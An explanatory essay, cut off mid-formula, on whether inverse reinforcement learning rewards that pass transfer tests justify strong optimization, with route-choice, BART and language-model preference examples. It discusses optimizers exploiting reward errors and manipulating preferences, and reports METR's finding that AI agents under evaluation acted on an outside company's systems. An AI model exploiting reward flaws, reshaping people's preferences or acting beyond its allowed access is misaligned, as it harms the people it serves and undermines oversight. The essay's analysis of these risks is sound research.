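# Does predicting behavior after modest changes justify optimizing an inferred reward far outside observed conditions?

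## What does a transfer test show about an inferred reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of methods for inferring what a person or other agent values from what they do. It produces a reward function, which assigns each situation or action a number meant to represent how much the agent values it. Researchers often check this function with a transfer test, in which they infer the reward in one environment, change the environment, and see whether the reward still predicts what the agent does. For instance, a road planner might fit a model to this year's commuting and compare its forecast with the traffic after a new road opens.

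Some researchers hope to use inferred rewards for more than forecasting traffic. Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers, describe a proposal they associate mainly with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which IRL would eventually supply human values to artificial agents. These agents would be much more powerful than any person and act on a much wider scale, and they would maximize the inferred reward in conditions that nobody has observed. The question is whether passing a transfer test does anything to justify using the reward this way.

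### The basic terms

IRL usually models behavior as a Markov decision process, in which someone acts repeatedly and the result of each action depends partly on chance. For a commuter driving to work, a state is their situation at one moment, such as the junction they have reached and the time. An action is a choice available in that state, such as turning onto the motorway. The transition law, also called the dynamics, gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another, so it includes the chance of a traffic jam. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and so describes the commuter's driving habits.

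The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of time the policy spends in each state and action, usually with later visits counting for less. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that a policy's expected total reward is its occupancy measure multiplied by the reward, entry by entry, and summed. A mistake in the reward for some situation therefore doesn't affect the expected total reward of a policy that never reaches that situation.

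Regret is the true reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a quantity of this kind to score an inferred reward. They compute the best policy for the inferred reward under a given transition law, then measure how much less true reward it earns than the best policy for the true reward under the same law.

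In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. People are not optimal, so in practice the inference also needs a behavior model, an assumption that links rewards to choices. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate treat a behavior model as a function from rewards to policies. Most IRL methods assume that the person always picks a best action, picks better actions more often but with random errors, or maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Skalse and Abate expect any such model to be at least somewhat wrong outside very narrow domains.

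### A commuter and a new road

Suppose the commuter has two ways to work. The motorway takes 20 minutes and costs 4 dollars, and the town road takes 35 minutes and is free. Tolls vary by the hour and traffic by the day, so a year of records lets an analyst separate the commuter's dislike of minutes from their dislike of tolls. Say the fitted utility is

$$V = -0.1 \times \text{minutes} - 0.3 \times \text{dollars}$$

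so that a dollar weighs as much as three minutes. The motorway scores −3.2 and the town road −3.5.

Economists were fitting utilities like this long before IRL existed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces modern IRL back to Daniel McFadden's 1974 model of choice. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of travel models, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) explain that a standard route-choice model and a common form of IRL use the same equations under certain assumptions. The commuter's utility can therefore stand in for an inferred reward.

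To get from scores to behavior, the analyst adds McFadden's behavior model, in which the probability of taking road $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}.$$

With two roads, the formula predicts that the commuter will take the motorway on 57 mornings in 100. Then a new road opens that takes 25 minutes and has a toll of 1 dollar. Its score is −2.8, and the same formula predicts 46 mornings on the new road, 31 on the motorway and 23 on the town road. If the commuter's choices over the next hundred mornings are close to these predictions, the utility has passed a transfer test.

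Passing the test is evidence for the inferred reward, because a record of the commuter's old policy has no entry for a road that did not exist, and a theory that the commuter simply likes motorways would not have predicted the switch. Such transfer is the usual argument for inferring rewards. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi (2018) likewise argue in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward carries over. Their examples are mild, though, such as more noise in the transition law or some additional states.

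Researchers have run tests of this kind on route choice, the field closest to the commuter example. Zhao and Liang, in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022), recovered a reward from drivers' recorded trajectories. Tran and colleagues count this work as showing that a model can predict routes to destinations absent from the training data. But Tran and colleagues find much less evidence on how well learned models forecast responses to an actual intervention, such as a toll or a closure, or transfer from one road network to another. Researchers in this field have often not yet run these more demanding tests.

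### Predicting with a reward and optimizing it

Predicting with the fitted utility is quite different from optimizing it. To predict what the commuter will do, the analyst combines the utility with the behavior model. To optimize, the analyst drops the behavior model and has a stronger agent, such as the software of a self-driving car, find whatever scores highest. Arora and Doshi list both uses among the applications of IRL. An early case of prediction was forecasting the routes of taxis. In the well-known case of optimization, researchers inferred an expert remote-control helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features of flight, then trained the helicopter on the resulting reward until it could fly advanced maneuvers. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) uses two terms from economics to draw a closely related contrast. It calls a model descriptive if it captures behavior as it is and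 normative if it specifies the best behavior for some utility.

Much of the theory makes assumptions under which predicting behavior and optimizing the reward are the same problem. Villin and colleagues assume that the expert acts optimally for an objective that includes a bonus for randomness, so the best policy for that objective is also the forecast of what the expert will do. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), call a reward transferable if its optimal policy under a new transition law matches the optimal policy for the expert's true reward. That definition concerns optimization, whereas a transfer test on a real commuter checks only whether forecasts match behavior. If the commuter makes mistakes, or the optimizer has options the commuter lacked, accurate forecasts don't guarantee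 that optimizing the reward will give good results.

The model predicts that the commuter will pass up the new road on 54 mornings in 100, although that road has the highest score. Those choices may be errors, such as driving the old way while half asleep. Or they may have a reason that the utility leaves out, such as a child to drop at a school by the motorway exit. The forecast is equally good either way. An optimizer, however, has to treat each choice as one or the other, and by default it treats all 54 as errors and takes the new road every day. Tran and colleagues make this point about the randomness in such models generally. It can represent tastes the analyst has not observed or the limited precision of the person choosing, and the two readings have different implications once conditions change.

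The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks this is the main difficulty. He argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a system mimic that person. To do better than the person, the system needs a model of the person's mistakes, which specifies what parts of the behavior to discard, and predictive accuracy doesn't help determine which parts those are. He grants that a simple model of mistakes may be good enough in a narrow domain such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would be for designing a city or running a company.

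Steinhardt and Evans ran a small simulation in which the inferred reward depended heavily on the assumed error model. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. They inferred how much she cares about finishing it under two models. The first assumed that she is rational apart from random noise, and the second allowed that she might also overweight the near future, as procrastinators do. After she had waited six days, the first model assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task, while the second never did. An assistant using the first model would have had good reason, given that estimate, to cancel the task on day six.

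The fitted utility can also leave out something the commuter cares about. Suppose the commuter cares about safety, and the true reward subtracts 2 for each point on a danger scale. All three roads are ordinary main roads with a danger of 1, so each loses 2 points and the differences between them stay the same. The formula for $P(i)$ depends only on those differences, so the true reward and the fitted one give identical forecasts. The fitted utility therefore passes the new-road test, and the result doesn't reveal that danger is missing.

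A self-driving car optimizing the inferred reward can take a winding quarry lane, which has a danger of 4, at a speed no human driver could hold. It would arrive in 12 minutes without a toll.

| Road | Fitted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | −3.2 | −5.2 |
| Town road | −3.5 | −5.5 |
| New road | −2.8 | −4.8 |
| Quarry lane at speed | −1.2 | −9.2 |

The quarry lane scores highest by a wide margin under the fitted reward but lowest under the true reward. Choosing it over the new road gives a regret of 4.4, which is as bad for the commuter as 44 extra minutes of driving every morning.

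A transfer test can reveal a missing safety term if some of its options are more dangerous than others. If the lane at that speed had been open to the commuter during the test, the fitted utility would have predicted that the commuter would take it on 70 mornings in 100. The commuter would almost never have taken it, and the analyst would have seen that a term was missing. The test didn't expose the gap because all its options were equally dangerous, and the car then chose a more dangerous one. Karwowski and colleagues write that optimizing a policy against a learned reward in effect shifts the distribution of situations. The optimizer's occupancy measure, which describes how often it takes each action in each situation, differs from the commuter's, so a reward that was accurate for the commuter's may fail on the optimizer's. They also cite a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell on proxy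 rewards, which a system maximizes in place of the true reward. If the proxy depends on only some of the features that matter, then under certain assumptions optimizing it can do arbitrarily badly.

An inferred reward can also be badly wrong about something the person does every day. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time, and a model with the right goal but small errors elsewhere could easily be less accurate. Yet maximizing the first system's reward would serve the person badly, because that reward favors more boring work and assigns no value to the goal.

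### The argument in premises

Anyone who treats a passed transfer test as permission to optimize is relying on an argument like this:

1. The reward, inferred in one environment, predicted what the person did after the environment changed.
2. So the reward captures what the person wants.
3. So maximizing the reward is good for the person, wherever the maximum lies.

Economists who work with fitted utilities do not accept the move from 1 to 3 as it stands. Tran and colleagues hold that neither predictive accuracy nor a recovered reward establishes welfare by itself. Similarly, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts optimizing learned preferences as welfare analysis only if the reward has a "structural interpretation", roughly a meaning that stays fixed under the change in question. These objections leave open where the argument fails and whether it can be fixed.

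The strength of premise 1 depends on how the tested change compares, in size and kind, with the changes a capable optimizer would make. A new road between the same two towns may be a very small change by comparison. The step from premise 1 to premise 2 is safe only if wrong rewards would have failed the test. Many rewards fit the same behavior. Tran and colleagues list six explanations for a single detour around a toll, including a dislike of paying, a school deadline and a gap in the GPS record. A flexible enough reward can fit the detour whichever explanation is true, so assessing premise 2 requires asking which wrong rewards would also pass the transfer test.

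Premise 3 can fail even if premise 2 is nearly true. Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes the measure, suggests that a small error in the reward may grow. Experiments in which researchers strongly optimized learned rewards can be used to check this. A defender can reply that people extrapolate from limited tests all the time, often with success, but that reply needs an account of when it is reasonable to trust a reward outside the range of its tests. The defender might instead strengthen premise 1 by replacing the one new road with a long and varied sequence of tests. If premise 3 still does not follow, a weaker conclusion might follow about which uses a locally tested reward justifies.

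## How do the changes in validation tests compare with those a capable optimizer would make?

A transfer test leaves most of the world unchanged. The new road in the commuter's example left the two towns, the job and the car as they were, and differed from the older roads only in minutes and tolls. Economists and computer scientists have run such tests on rail passengers, taxi drivers, users of Google Maps and families in Mexico, and the forecasts were mostly accurate. More recently, researchers have run similar tests on language models, with mixed results. How far these results apply to a capable optimizer depends on what each test changed and what it left the same.

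### Tests on people

In the early 1970s, the San Francisco area was building an electric railway, the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART). Daniel McFadden, whose choice formula produced the commuter's forecasts, wanted an "acid test" of his method, so he forecast demand for this entirely new way of traveling. As he recounts in Access Magazine (2002), his team surveyed travelers in 1972 and 1973, then interviewed the same people again in 1975, once BART was running. The official forecast predicted that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's model predicted 6.3%, and the actual share was 6.2%.

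| Way of getting to work | Actual share of trips | Predicted share of trips | Forecast error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.2% | 6.3% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 12.2% | 14.9% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 21.7% | 22.9% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 59.9% | 55.8% | −4.1 |

The other predictions were less exact. The forecast for buses was more than a fifth too high, and the one for driving alone was about four percentage points too low. McFadden concedes in the Access Magazine article that his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport. That mistake alone should have made the BART forecast too high, so another mistake presumably offset it.

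BART was a new option, but McFadden described it, like every other way of traveling, by attributes such as the number of blocks to a stop and the time spent waiting. The region's bus riders already dealt with both. The forecast therefore involved a new combination of familiar quantities, for the same travelers making the same sort of trip about two years later.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested IRL on a smaller change. They recorded 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, fitted a reward to a fifth of the usable trips, and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their starting points and destinations. Both sets came from the same drivers, city and weeks, so only the trips differed. The reward depended on 22 features of a route, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of sharp left turns. Because these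 features didn't identify particular streets, the reward could also score streets that no driver had used in the training data.

On average, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the one the driver took. Always picking the fastest route, without learning anything from the drivers, gave 72%. So most of the overlap came from taxi drivers' preference for arriving quickly, and the inferred reward added six or seven points. Arora and Doshi warn against relying on the share of choices that match, because a difference at a single crucial point can matter more than agreement everywhere else.

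*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a much larger experiment. Google researchers fitted rewards to 110 million trips on a worldwide road network and tested them on 10 million more. All the trips came from the same two weeks, and the researchers divided them by date, so the test measured how well a reward learned on some days predicted driving on others. The route with the highest learned reward matched the driver's entire route in 49.6% of cases. Google's hand-tuned rule, which combined travel time with penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads, matched 42.8%.

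The Google team also ran a harder test. They had trained a separate reward for each geographic region, and accuracy fell when they applied one region's reward to another. They attributed the drop to local preferences. The change was fairly modest, because drivers in both regions were still choosing among ordinary roads, yet it made the predictions worse.

The Mexican program PROGRESA provided a test with a larger change in incentives. It paid families to send their children to school, and the government introduced it as a randomized experiment. In *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, Wolpin and Todd (2006) modeled how parents decide about schooling and having children. They estimated the model using only data from before the program began, and its predictions tracked the measured effects.

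No family in the data used to build the model had received the subsidy, so in one sense its value was entirely outside the observed range. The forecast was possible because a child who goes to school gives up a wage, and these wages varied between communities. Under suitable assumptions, paying a family for attendance is like lowering the wage its child could earn. The assumptions are open to question. Other economists fitted a model to data from the experiment itself and found that the grant raised enrollment much more than an equivalent cut in child wages would.

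Wolpin and Todd then used their model to compare alternative policies. This is closer to optimization than anything in the taxi study, since an analyst who can score many subsidy schedules can look for the best one. But the experiment had checked the model's forecasts only for the schedule Mexico used.

### Tests on language models

Several groups have recently tried to infer the preferences of language models. They ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, fit a utility to the answers, and check whether that utility predicts what the model does elsewhere. Unlike in the tests on people, the researchers keep the options much the same but look at a different type of behavior.

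In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models which recipient they preferred in every pairing of 72 possible donation recipients (2,556 pairs). In separate conversations, they asked the models which recipient a user should give money to. The two rankings were almost the same, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When they asked each model how to divide $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlations were still 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low.

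The researchers then gave the models reading questions and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two of the models did slightly better when the money went to recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. In the model with the strongest effect, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. On longer tasks that required tools, they found no effect, though they caution that these experiments were too small to detect a weak one.

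Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found an even wider gap between choices and performance. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices over outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and these utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

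When Zhou and Ackerman told the models that the competition was important and that they had to perform well, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time. The models could therefore write better, and the judges could tell when they did, but the utilities didn't predict when this would happen.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test that stays closer to the original choices. The researchers fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict what the same models would do in the final round of games, when they had no later move to plan for. The predictions still differed from the observed outcomes, most consistently in how much money the model kept for itself.

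This evidence has little direct bearing on people. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to do their best regardless of their preferences, and most people have had no comparable training. But the experiments show that a utility can predict one type of behavior almost perfectly and another type hardly at all. Even high accuracy on held-out choices is therefore evidence about further choices of that type, not necessarily about other behavior.

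### What an optimizer would change

In all of these tests, someone other than the agent maximizing the reward chose what to change. A capable optimizer would choose the changes itself and would have little reason to leave fixed what the tests left fixed.

The most obvious difference is in the available options. McFadden had to score one addition to a short list of ways to travel. To save computing time, Ziebart and colleagues fitted their reward by comparing the drivers' routes with a short, fixed set of reasonably good alternatives, so how the reward ranked absurd routes had no influence on the fit. An optimizer considers anything it can do, and the quarry lane at superhuman speed is a mild example. A more capable system might also create options, perhaps by persuading the commuter's employer to move the office or the city to close a road to everyone else. The commuter's utility would score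 each of these, since its only inputs are minutes and dollars.

In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that AI agents under evaluation had acted on an outside company's systems the month before. The agents weren't maximizing a reward inferred from human behavior, so the incident is evidence about how far capable agents can reach, not about how inferred rewards fail.

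An optimizer might also act on a much larger scale. One commuter can switch to the new road without slowing it down, but if a navigation service sends ten thousand drivers there, the trip will take longer than 25 minutes. The Google Maps paper used travel times estimated from historical traffic, which describe roads as they were before any new recommendations. A similar problem could arise with school subsidies. If enough children stop working, wages for those who still work may rise above the levels used in the model.

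Some of what people care about hardly shows up in individual choices. One extra car on a quiet street bothers almost nobody, so we can learn very little from a driver's routes about how much the residents would mind a thousand. Fast changes make this problem worse because they leave less time to notice a mistake. Software can reroute a city's traffic within minutes, whereas BART took years to build and McFadden's team could interview passengers afterwards.

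Time horizons also differ, since the recorded taxi trips lasted roughly 15 minutes on average, whereas an optimizer might plan for decades. Suppose an analyst infers that someone values a benefit one year away at 97% of a benefit today, but the true figure is 95%. The two figures are hard to tell apart over one year, and a test on short trips could not distinguish them. But a benefit fifty years away is worth $0.97^{50} \approx 0.22$ of a benefit today by the inferred figure and $0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$ by the true one, so the analyst overrates it almost threefold.

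An optimizer can also affect things that the reward doesn't include. In ordinary driving, these tend to vary with things the reward does include. For example, major roads usually have fewer pedestrians than side streets, so a reward that favors major roads may look as if it accounts for pedestrian safety. It will predict routes well while that pattern holds. An optimizer looking for the fastest trip could find the exceptions, such as a wide road beside a school, and use them when children are arriving or leaving.

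Finally, the optimizer might change people's preferences. If the analyst infers the reward once and fixes it, the optimizer gains nothing directly from such a change, but it may cause one by accident and keep serving preferences that people no longer have. If the system keeps updating the reward from people's behavior, it may be able to score better by making people easier to satisfy. None of the tests on people examined either possibility.

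McFadden writes in Access Magazine that people's choices depend on their perceptions, which depend on context, particularly when the options are unfamiliar. He gives the example of a diagram, inspired by the map in a tourist brochure, that makes the wine town of St. Emilion look closer to Bordeaux than its rival Margaux does, although the distances are equal. He doubts that the illusion explains St. Emilion's crowds. He thinks people learn to distrust their impressions and adopt protective rules, such as adding up the distances on a map, which is why simple forecasts are often approximately right. But people learned those rules by dealing with ordinary brochures and salespeople, so there is much less reason to expect the rules to work against a system that is far better at persuasion.

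### How an experimenter and an optimizer choose

Suppose an optimizer could make only changes as small as those in the tests. There would still be a difference in how it chose them. Write the inferred reward of an option $x$ as

$$\hat{R}(x) = R(x) + e(x),$$

where $R(x)$ is the true reward and $e(x)$ is the error. An experimenter doesn't know the errors and usually picks a change for some unrelated reason. McFadden used BART because it was about to open. Across many tests chosen this way, the errors that the experimenter happens to meet should be fairly typical.

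An optimizer picks the option with the highest $\hat{R}(x)$. An option can score highly because it is good or because its score is too high, so the optimizer tends to pick overrated options even if the errors average zero overall. Suppose the commuter has 16 equally good routes, and the inferred reward for each one is off by a random amount with a standard deviation equal to two minutes of driving. The route with the highest score will be overrated by about three and a half minutes on average, compared with zero for a route picked at random. The effect is weaker when the routes differ a lot in quality, because then a high score mostly reflects a better route.

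Something like this can happen when people choose projects by their forecasts. *BART's First Five Years*, a 1979 impact study, found that ridership was lower than many had predicted and attributed this partly to the optimism of the predictions. McFadden also says that the official forecast contained some "boosterism". One railway can't establish a general pattern, but if planners tend to build whatever has the highest predicted ridership, they should expect actual ridership to fall short of the predictions on average.

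The Google Maps project provides a small example of an error that would hardly affect the average in a test on ten million trips around the world. Google's map data wrongly marked a road in Nottingham as private property because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The learned reward compensated by adding a large bonus to that stretch of road, which improved the predictions. If someone later fixed the map but left the reward unchanged, the road would be overrated, and the routing software would send drivers along it even when there was a better route.

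The researchers also required the reward for every stretch of road to be zero or negative. Without this rule, if a loop of road had a positive total reward, a planner would score best by circling it and never arriving. Tests on recorded trips would probably not reveal this problem, particularly because the researchers had removed trips with loops from their data.

Google Maps is nonetheless a case of successful optimization. It recommends the route with the highest inferred reward rather than imitating the mixture of routes that drivers take. This works partly because every candidate route follows existing roads and drivers can ignore a recommendation they think is silly, so the optimizer has very little room to exploit mistakes in the inferred reward.

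Ziebart and colleagues give a theoretical reason why imitation is safer. They rely on an earlier result, which assumes that the drivers' reward is a weighted sum of route features. If a system's routes have the same average amount of each feature as the drivers' routes, the system will do exactly as well as the drivers, even if the analyst gets the weights completely wrong. But the system can only do better than the drivers by departing from their averages, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

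### Measuring how far an optimizer has moved

A simple way to optimize a reward is best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ plans from the original policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The usual measure of how far this moves the policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely each chosen plan has become and is expressed in nats when the logarithm is natural.

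To calculate the divergence, let $F$ be the fraction of the original policy's plans that score below a given plan. If no two plans tie, picking the best of $n$ multiplies the probability of that plan by $nF^{n-1}$. The average of $\ln F$ over the plans that win is $-1/n$, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Ties can only make the divergence smaller, so this is the most that the policy can move.

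| Plans sampled | Maximum divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 |

Choosing among sixteen samples produces a divergence of 1.8 nats from the original policy, and a chosen plan is typically about six times as likely as it was under that policy. Choosing among a million samples produces only seven times the divergence, 12.8 nats, but a chosen plan is then typically about 370,000 times as likely.

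These numbers don't cover anything the original policy would never do. Picking the best of $n$ samples can make a plan at most $n$ times as likely, so a plan with zero probability stays at zero. The commuter never drives down the quarry lane at superhuman speed, so that plan won't appear in any number of samples from the commuter's policy. A car that searches through possible routes directly can find it on the first morning. The KL divergence from the commuter's policy to the car's is then infinite, and it would also be infinite if the car had done something far worse.

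The measure is equally unhelpful for small changes. The commuter had no chance of taking the new road before it opened, so switching to it counts as an infinite move, as does every trip on BART. Picking the best of a million plans, however, moves the policy by less than 13 nats. Theorists of IRL sometimes compare environments by the principal angle between their transition laws. This angle reflects how much a second environment could add to the evidence about the reward, but it doesn't measure how far an optimizer has gone either.

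McFadden's approach suggests comparing options by their attributes. The new road takes 25 minutes and costs 1 dollar, both between the values for the motorway and the town road, so by this measure it is well inside the data. The quarry lane takes 12 minutes, while the fastest recorded trip took about 20, so an analyst who checked would at least know they were extrapolating the reward. The check would still miss the lane's danger, because the model doesn't include danger as an attribute.

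## Which wrong rewards pass the same tests?

A utility that leaves out danger passes the new-road test because all the roads in the test are equally dangerous. Many other wrong rewards would pass it too. For the standard behavior models, IRL theorists have worked out exactly which rewards produce the same behavior in one environment, and partly worked out how those rewards affect behavior when the environment changes.

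### Rewards that produce the same behavior

Suppose we change a driver's true reward by subtracting 1 for taking the turn onto a bridge and adding 1 for being on the bridge. Both changes are large, since 1 is worth ten minutes of driving on the driver's scale. But any trip that takes the turn includes both, so they cancel out. The altered reward therefore gives every route the same total as the true reward and predicts the same driving.

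Ng, Harada and Russell described the general version of this change in 1999. Researchers call it potential shaping. Choose any number $v(s)$ for each state $s$, and replace the true reward $r(s,a)$ with

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

Here $P$ is the transition law and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward now. The last term subtracts in advance what the altered reward will add, on average, in the next state. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel on average, except for the value of $v$ in the starting state. No decision changes the starting state, so every policy's average total shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the same. In the bridge example, $v$ is 1 on the bridge and 0 everywhere else, and there is no discounting.

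If people make random errors of the standard kind, potential shaping is the only ambiguity left. Suppose the driver applies McFadden's formula to the long-run value of each action. Then the driver's habits reveal how much better one turn is than another at the same junction, but they leave one number per junction undetermined. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the driver takes action $a$ in state $s$, the rewards that fit are exactly

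$$r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

with a different reward for each choice of $v$, apart from duplicates. An analyst with a perfect record of driving at 1,000 junctions would still have 1,000 numbers to choose freely. The ambiguity is even greater if the driver never makes mistakes. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behavior at all.

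The commuter's utility avoids this problem because it has only two parameters, a weight on minutes and a weight on dollars, and no choice of weights can produce the bridge alteration. IRL researchers often want much more flexible rewards because they don't know in advance what people care about.

### What happens when the environment changes

Potential shaping is harmless only under the transition law used to calculate it. Suppose the city builds a ramp that leads onto the bridge without the turn. The altered reward still adds 1 for being on the bridge but no longer subtracts 1 beforehand, so a car maximizing it would drive up to ten extra minutes to use the ramp.

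In general, if the transition law changes from $P$ to $P'$ and the analyst keeps the altered reward, the shaping terms leave behind

$$\gamma \sum_{s'} \left[P'(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\right] v(s')$$

at every step. This is a bonus for any action that now leads to states with high $v$ more often than it used to. Changing the discount factor has a similar effect, because the amounts subtracted in advance no longer match the amounts added later.

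Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that a reward inferred using any of the three most common behavior models is not guaranteed to transfer to a different transition law or discount factor. An analyst who knows the person's policy perfectly and has the right behavior model could still infer a reward that leads to the wrong policy in the new environment.

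The ambiguity grows further if the reward can depend on how an action turns out, as Skalse and Abate allow. Suppose a ferry runs on a random half of mornings, and the commuter has to drive to the dock to find out whether it's running. An altered reward adds 5 when the ferry runs and subtracts 5 when it doesn't. The average change is zero, so the altered reward predicts the same decisions about driving to the dock. If the ferry starts running on 60% of mornings, the average change becomes $0.6 \times 5 - 0.4 \times 5 = 1$, and the altered reward overrates every trip to the dock by the equivalent of ten minutes of driving. With 50 in place of 5, it would overrate each trip by 100 minutes.

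A small change in the environment can therefore turn an invisible error into a large one, so it can also be a good test. An analyst who watched the commuter after the ferry improved would see far fewer trips to the dock than the altered reward predicted.

### A reward with the wrong sign

Other changes look large but reveal almost nothing. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour) gives an example in which the inferred reward is the negative of the true one. A person is always in either a good state, worth 1 per step, or a bad state, worth 0. At each step, they press a left or right button, which may affect the next state. The behavior model adds a bonus for unpredictability, and the discount factor is 0.9. After observing the person in environments A and B, the analyst infers that the good state is worth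 −1.

| Environment | Effect of the buttons | Result for the reversed reward |
|---|---|---|
| A (observed) | None. The next state is bad with probability 75%. | Fits the behavior perfectly |
| B (observed) | Very slight. The next state is bad with probability 25%, plus a small amount β after pressing left in the bad state. | Fits almost perfectly if β is small |
| C (new) | Complete control of the bad state. Left stays there, and right leads to the good state, which is permanent. | Optimizing it loses about 4.81 |

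The buttons do nothing in environment A, so the person presses them at random. Someone who hated the good state would do the same. In environment B, the person has a slight reason to avoid the left button while in the bad state. If β is 0.01, they press it about 49.8% of the time, whereas the reversed reward predicts about 50.2%. An analyst would need to observe more than 100,000 presses in the bad state to distinguish these two rates with a 5% chance of error.

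The buttons matter a great deal in environment C. Someone with the true reward who starts in the bad state presses right with a probability of about 79% at each step, so they soon escape. An optimizer of the reversed reward presses right only about 4% of the time. The loss of 4.81 is measured in total discounted reward, including the bonus for unpredictability, when the person is equally likely to start in either state. The best possible total is about 16.2. All of the loss comes from starting in the bad state, where the total falls from about 15.5 to 5.9. (As printed, the paper's formula for environment C has the left button act in the good state instead of the bad one. That would give a loss of only about 1.1, so it is probably a misprint.)

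The chance that the next state is bad falls from 75% in environment A to 25% in environment B, so the two are very different by the most obvious measure. But the chance falls equally for both buttons, so the person has no new reason to prefer one of them. Similarly, roadworks that added ten minutes to every route would greatly change the commuter's mornings but not the commuter's choices. Commuters with quite different values would also keep making the same choices as before, so correctly predicting this would be very weak evidence for the inferred reward.

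### How much a second environment reveals

A reward can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair. Under a given transition law, the changes that potential shaping can make to a reward form a flat subspace, like a line or a plane, and none of them changes the predicted behavior. Another transition law has its own subspace. If the analyst observes the same person under both laws, only errors that lie in both subspaces remain hidden.

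Both subspaces contain the constant rewards, because adding the same number to every reward doesn't affect behavior. Earlier theorists showed that if the subspaces share nothing else, knowing the person's exact policy in both environments determines the reward up to a constant. Environments A and B satisfy this condition for any β above zero. But their subspaces nearly coincide, and the analyst has only a finite record of the person's behavior, so that record may not rule out the reversed reward.

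Principal angles measure how close two such subspaces are to coinciding. The smallest angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constant rewards, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the second smallest, $\theta$. The rewards that fit one environment to within a small error can be pictured as a long strip, and the rewards that fit both environments lie where the two strips cross. Strips that cross at a right angle overlap in a small square around the true reward. If the strips are nearly parallel, the overlap is long and thin, so a reward can fit both environments and still be far from the true one.

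Their first theorem turns this into a bound. Suppose the person's behavior in each of the two environments is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal according to the inferred reward. Then optimizing that reward under any transition law loses at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma \sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

of the true objective. The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on matters such as how random the person's behavior is and how far ahead they plan. At a right angle, $\sin^2(\theta/2)$ is 0.5. At 0.1 radian, or about six degrees, it is 0.0025, so the bound is about 200 times as large for the same quality of fit.

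This theorem gives some support to extrapolating inferred rewards. Two well-chosen environments and a good enough fit are sufficient to extrapolate to every transition law, including laws nobody has observed. But the states, the actions and the true reward must stay the same. The theorem covers the case where the commuter's usual turns lead somewhere new, but not the case where the commuter can drive at a speed that was never available before.

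The second theorem is about rewards inferred in a single environment. Let $D$ be the largest distance between any two rewards the analyst considers possible, and let $\theta_{\max}$ be the largest principal angle between the observed transition law and a new one. Then optimizing the inferred reward under the new law loses at most

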